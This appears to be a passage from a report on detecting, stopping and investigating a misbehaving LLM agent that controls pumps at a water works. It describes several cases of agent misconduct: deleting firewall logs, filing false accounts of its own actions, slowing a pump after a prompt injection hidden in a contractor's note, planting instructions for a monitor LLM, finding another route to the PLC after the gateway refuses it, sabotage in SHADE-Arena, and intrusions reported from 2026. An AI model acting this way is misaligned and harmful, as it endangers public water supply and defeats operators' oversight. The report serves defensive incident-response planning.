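The gateway can give each request a number that the other systems copy into their logs. Modbus has no field for this number, but a recorder that only listens to the PLC's network can store each message's two-byte transaction identifier. An investigator can then use the identifier to match the recorder's entry with the gateway's. Identifiers repeat after 65,536 messages, so the investigator also needs the time of each message.

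The gateway should also log the requests it refuses. A run of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is stuck and looking for another way to do its task.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

An agent with access to its own logs can alter them, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The Australian guidance gives the example of an update agent that deleted firewall logs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach.

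At the water works, the gateway and the network recorder could send each entry through a data diode to a separate log server, where the agent has no account. Each entry could also include a hash of the one before it, so that changing an entry later would break the chain. An intruder who controlled the log server could recompute the whole chain, so the server should send its latest hash to head office every hour.

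Investigators have to check an agent's own account of its actions, as the false reports Joo and Kim described showed. The account is still worth keeping because the text the agent read and the reasoning it wrote may be the only place where a hidden instruction appears. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted more recording of this kind because network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection.

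That text can also mislead the monitor. If a second LLM reads the pump agent's reasoning to look for misuse, a contractor's note could contain an instruction for that LLM too. Under the October practices, organizations should treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor. A program that compares only numbers and fixed fields from the gateway doesn't interpret text as instructions, so it should decide when to stop a pump command.

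### Baselines and false alarms

A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour so that software can flag departures from it. An LLM agent may word its reasoning differently every time, so the baseline has to use features that vary less:

1. Engineers choose features from the gateway's log, such as the tools called, the size of speed changes, the number of requests an hour and the share refused.
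2. They record these for several weeks while the agent only recommends speeds. They keep nights, morning peaks and pump repairs separate, because a normal request during a repair may be strange at night.
3. They set a range for each feature. Six weeks contain only 1,008 hours, too few to define an event rarer than about one hour in 1,000. Simulated runs have to supply the rare conditions, such as a failed pump.
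4. They investigate each alarm and adjust the ranges.
5. They repeat the process after any change of model or prompt, because the old baseline describes a different agent.

In *暴走するAIエージェントにどう気づくか 挙動の異常を捉える「ABA」という新しい行動分析*, an @IT article sponsored by the security company Exabeam, Exabeam's chief AI officer Steve Wilson describes an invoice-processing agent that suddenly opens a personnel database. A baseline would catch that easily. The misuse at P-102 is much harder to catch because it involves the usual tool, the usual pump and a change of normal size. Checking whether each cut is backed by an approved maintenance restriction would work better here.

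Wilson also argues that a hijacked agent drifts from normal behaviour gradually, which leaves time to react, though his own experience suggests the time can be short. He built a personal assistant agent with security features, and by the next morning his company's testers had extracted all his personal data from it. The pump agent could reach its lower limit of 60% in half an hour.

False alarms limit how sensitive a baseline can be. *KI-Agenten handeln über ihren Auftrag hinaus* reports that BeyondTrust, another security company, counted 1.28 million shell commands that coding agents requested over four weeks. The table applies two assumed false-alarm rates to those agents and to the pump agent.

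| | Actions a day | False alarms a day at 1% | False alarms a day at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust's coding agents | About 45,700 | 457 | 46 |
| Pump agent | 144 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

Even at the lower rate, the water works gets about 53 false alarms a year. If real misuse occurs once a year, operators will investigate about 53 harmless events for each real one, and they may start to dismiss alarms without checking them. A false alarm that automatically blocks the agent does more harm, because the pumps then stay at their last speeds while demand changes. The water works could return the agent to only recommending speeds when it detects an unusual pattern, and block it automatically only for events with no innocent explanation.

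One such event is the use of a canary, a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The October practices recommend canaries to catch agents that have left their intended boundaries. The water works could put a false PLC password in a folder that the pump agent has no reason to open, and any attempt to use it would trigger a block.

Tests of how well monitors detect sabotage by AI agents come from settings unlike an industrial plant. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a legitimate task and a secret harmful one in simulated software environments, and tested whether other models could spot the sabotage. The best monitor would rate a sabotaged run as more suspicious than a harmless one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That monitor is too unreliable to be allowed to stop a pump automatically, although newer ones may do better. A NIST (2026)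 review of how organizations monitor AI after deployment found repeated calls for more guidance on methods, so plant owners have no settled procedure to copy.

### Revoking access before the next command

At 14:05 an operator notices that no approved restriction covers P-102 and revokes the agent's access. The agent has just renewed its 15-minute token, which is valid until 14:20. The authorization server won't renew it again, but a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until then.

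| Time | Gateway checks only signature and expiry | Gateway also checks revocation on every call |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | First cut: 73%, 91.25 litres a second | First cut: 73%, 91.25 litres a second |
| 14:05 | Token still works | Gateway refuses the agent |
| 14:10 | Second cut: 68%, 85 litres a second | 73%, 91.25 litres a second |
| 14:20 | Token expires before a third cut | 73%, 91.25 litres a second |

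The town is 12.5 litres a second short in the first case and 6.25 in the second. The difference is small because the rate limit allows only one cut between 14:05 and 14:20. With a token valid all day, the agent would reach 60% at 14:30 and leave the town 22.5 litres a second short. Without a rate limit, it could go straight to 60% at 14:00, and revoking its access five minutes later would not prevent any of the shortfall.

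A gateway can check revocation by looking up the agent in a list on its own disk, which takes almost no time, but the list has to be current. If the gateway fetched a new copy every 10 minutes, the 14:05 revocation might not reach it until after the second cut, so the operator's command should update the gateway's list directly. This also works when the plant has lost its outside connection.

To withdraw an agent's access, the gateway should refuse the agent's identity and everything delegated from it, and close the agent's open connections. Cancelling one token is not enough, because the agent could use its certificate to request another, its sub-agents hold their own tokens, and an existing connection may stay open after the certificate behind it is cancelled. If an intruder may have copied the signing keys, the plant has to replace those too.

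### The order of a shutdown

Workshop participants warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The water works should therefore settle the order of a shutdown in advance:

1. **Block new commands.** The gateway refuses speed requests from the pump agent and its sub-agents. This takes effect at once, and the operator can reverse it if the alarm was false.
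2. **Settle commands in progress.** The gateway reads all three speed registers to find out which commands the PLCs have carried out, and discards any still waiting.
3. **Hand over control.** The PLC's fixed program or an operator takes over the pump speeds.
4. **Revoke credentials.** Staff cancel the agent's tokens, certificate and accounts, including its access to the historian.
5. **Check the physical state.** An operator compares flow, tank level and motor current with the log, and corrects the speeds.

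The third step could make this incident worse. The PLC's program divides demand by 3.75 to get the speed of each pump, and the faulty meter still reads 200. The PLC would therefore set all three pumps to 53.3% and leave the town 50 litres a second short, eight times the shortage the agent caused. An operator has to check the meter against the tank level first, and in this incident should set the speeds by hand. When the PLC takes over, it should start from the current speeds and change them gradually.

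Staff revoke the agent's key fourth because the block in the first step has already stopped the agent from changing speeds. If a thief has the key, or it opens systems that the gateway doesn't protect, staff should revoke it immediately after the block. If an agent is working in an engineer's session, its commands don't pass through the gateway, so staff should end the session instead.

Unplugging the agent's server is a poor substitute for these steps. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop found that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that uses several tools and services. At the water works, a sub-agent on another server could keep running.

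### When a sudden cut is dangerous

Stopping an agent is different from stopping the equipment it controls. If staff cut power to all three pumps to stop the agent, the moving water could cause a pressure surge strong enough to burst a pipe. Staff should instead withdraw the agent's control of the pumps and leave them running, unless the pumps themselves are the danger.

Even cutting off only the agent can leave a job half done. For example, an agent with wider powers might lose access while taking a pump out of service, after closing the outlet valve but before stopping the motor. The trapped water would heat up and could wreck the pump within minutes. The safest response would be to let a fixed procedure finish the job. Continuous control has a similar problem, because an agent's last settings for steam or chemicals suit only the conditions when it chose them.

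Revoking an agent's access can also cut off people who still need it. If the pump agent shares an account with the operators' screens, cancelling the account leaves the control room unable to monitor the plant. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends listing a system's non-human identities before an incident and preparing a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what staff can isolate without breaking production and what would be lost by doing nothing. If nobody acts at P-102, the town loses 22,500 litres an hour after the first cut, so the operator has a few minutes to check the meter.

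Staff with poor records may not know how far an incident has spread. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organizations in this position may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. In a water network, one misbehaving agent could then lead to a town losing its water supply.

### The October 2026 incident document

The ten practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but add that they may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. Several apply to the water works with little change. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover a failed monitor as well as a misbehaving agent. If the log server stops receiving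 entries, the gateway could hold the pumps at their current speeds and block the agent until logging resumes.

During recovery, before restarting an agent, staff should confirm that the logs and shutdown mechanisms work and that the new controls would have caught the incident. At the water works, an engineer could replay the 14:00 request to check whether a rule that compares the demand figure with the tank level catches it.

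The document's central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits or oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA include the unauthorized use of physical actuators among their examples. But they count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, which produces an odd division at a plant:

| Event at the water works | SI control incident? |
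|---|---|
| The gateway refuses 85%, and the agent finds another route to the PLC | Yes |
| A contractor's hidden instruction makes the agent slow P-102 | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| A thief uses the agent's key to slow P-102 | No, because the agent did not act |

The last two would still be cybersecurity incidents. The distinction helps developers find out whether a model departed from its task on its own, but an operator who sees a tank's water level falling needs to respond the same way in all three cases and may not learn the cause for days. The water works should therefore start its procedure from the physical effect.

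### Organizations harmed by somebody else's agent

An organization can suffer an incident without running an agent, as Services Australia did. The October document tells developers to create channels for reports from affected third parties, notify those whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It does not set out what the harmed organization should do.

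In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticizes the NIST document for omitting identity systems from the layers to monitor. The document lists only the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network. Identity systems hold the harmed organization's best evidence because they record which account or token an intruder used. He also says that the document tells developers to revoke only the credentials they control, which leaves the harmed organization to find and cancel the rest.

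Late notice makes this harder. The article gives three delays from 2026, which measure different things. The last column assumes that the organization deletes logs after 90 days, which the article describes as typical, and that it receives notice on the day the delay ends.

| Incident | Delay | Days left to save the logs |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days until detection | 18 |
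| An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia | 6 |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | About four months until Google confirmed it | None |

The Medicare figure fits OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which dates from September, since 84 days after 18 June is 10 September. The other two figures come only from the article. Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the worst delays may involve incidents that nobody has found yet.

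A water works can easily keep its logs for more than 90 days. If each of the pump agent's 144 daily decisions takes two kilobytes, a year of gateway records fills only about 105 megabytes. Firewall and network recordings are much larger, but the plant could keep a summary of every connection to a PLC for a year or more.

Contracts can shorten the delay for agents that the water works buys. NIST's workshop participants wanted stronger terms on incident notification. The water works could require a telephone call within 24 hours, since an email about a running pump might go unread overnight. A contract does not protect against a stranger's agent, whose developer may not know whom to call, so the water works should publish a security contact that somebody checks every day. It should also treat any unexplained command to a PLC as an intrusion and report it to the authorities without waiting to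 learn whether a person or an agent sent it.
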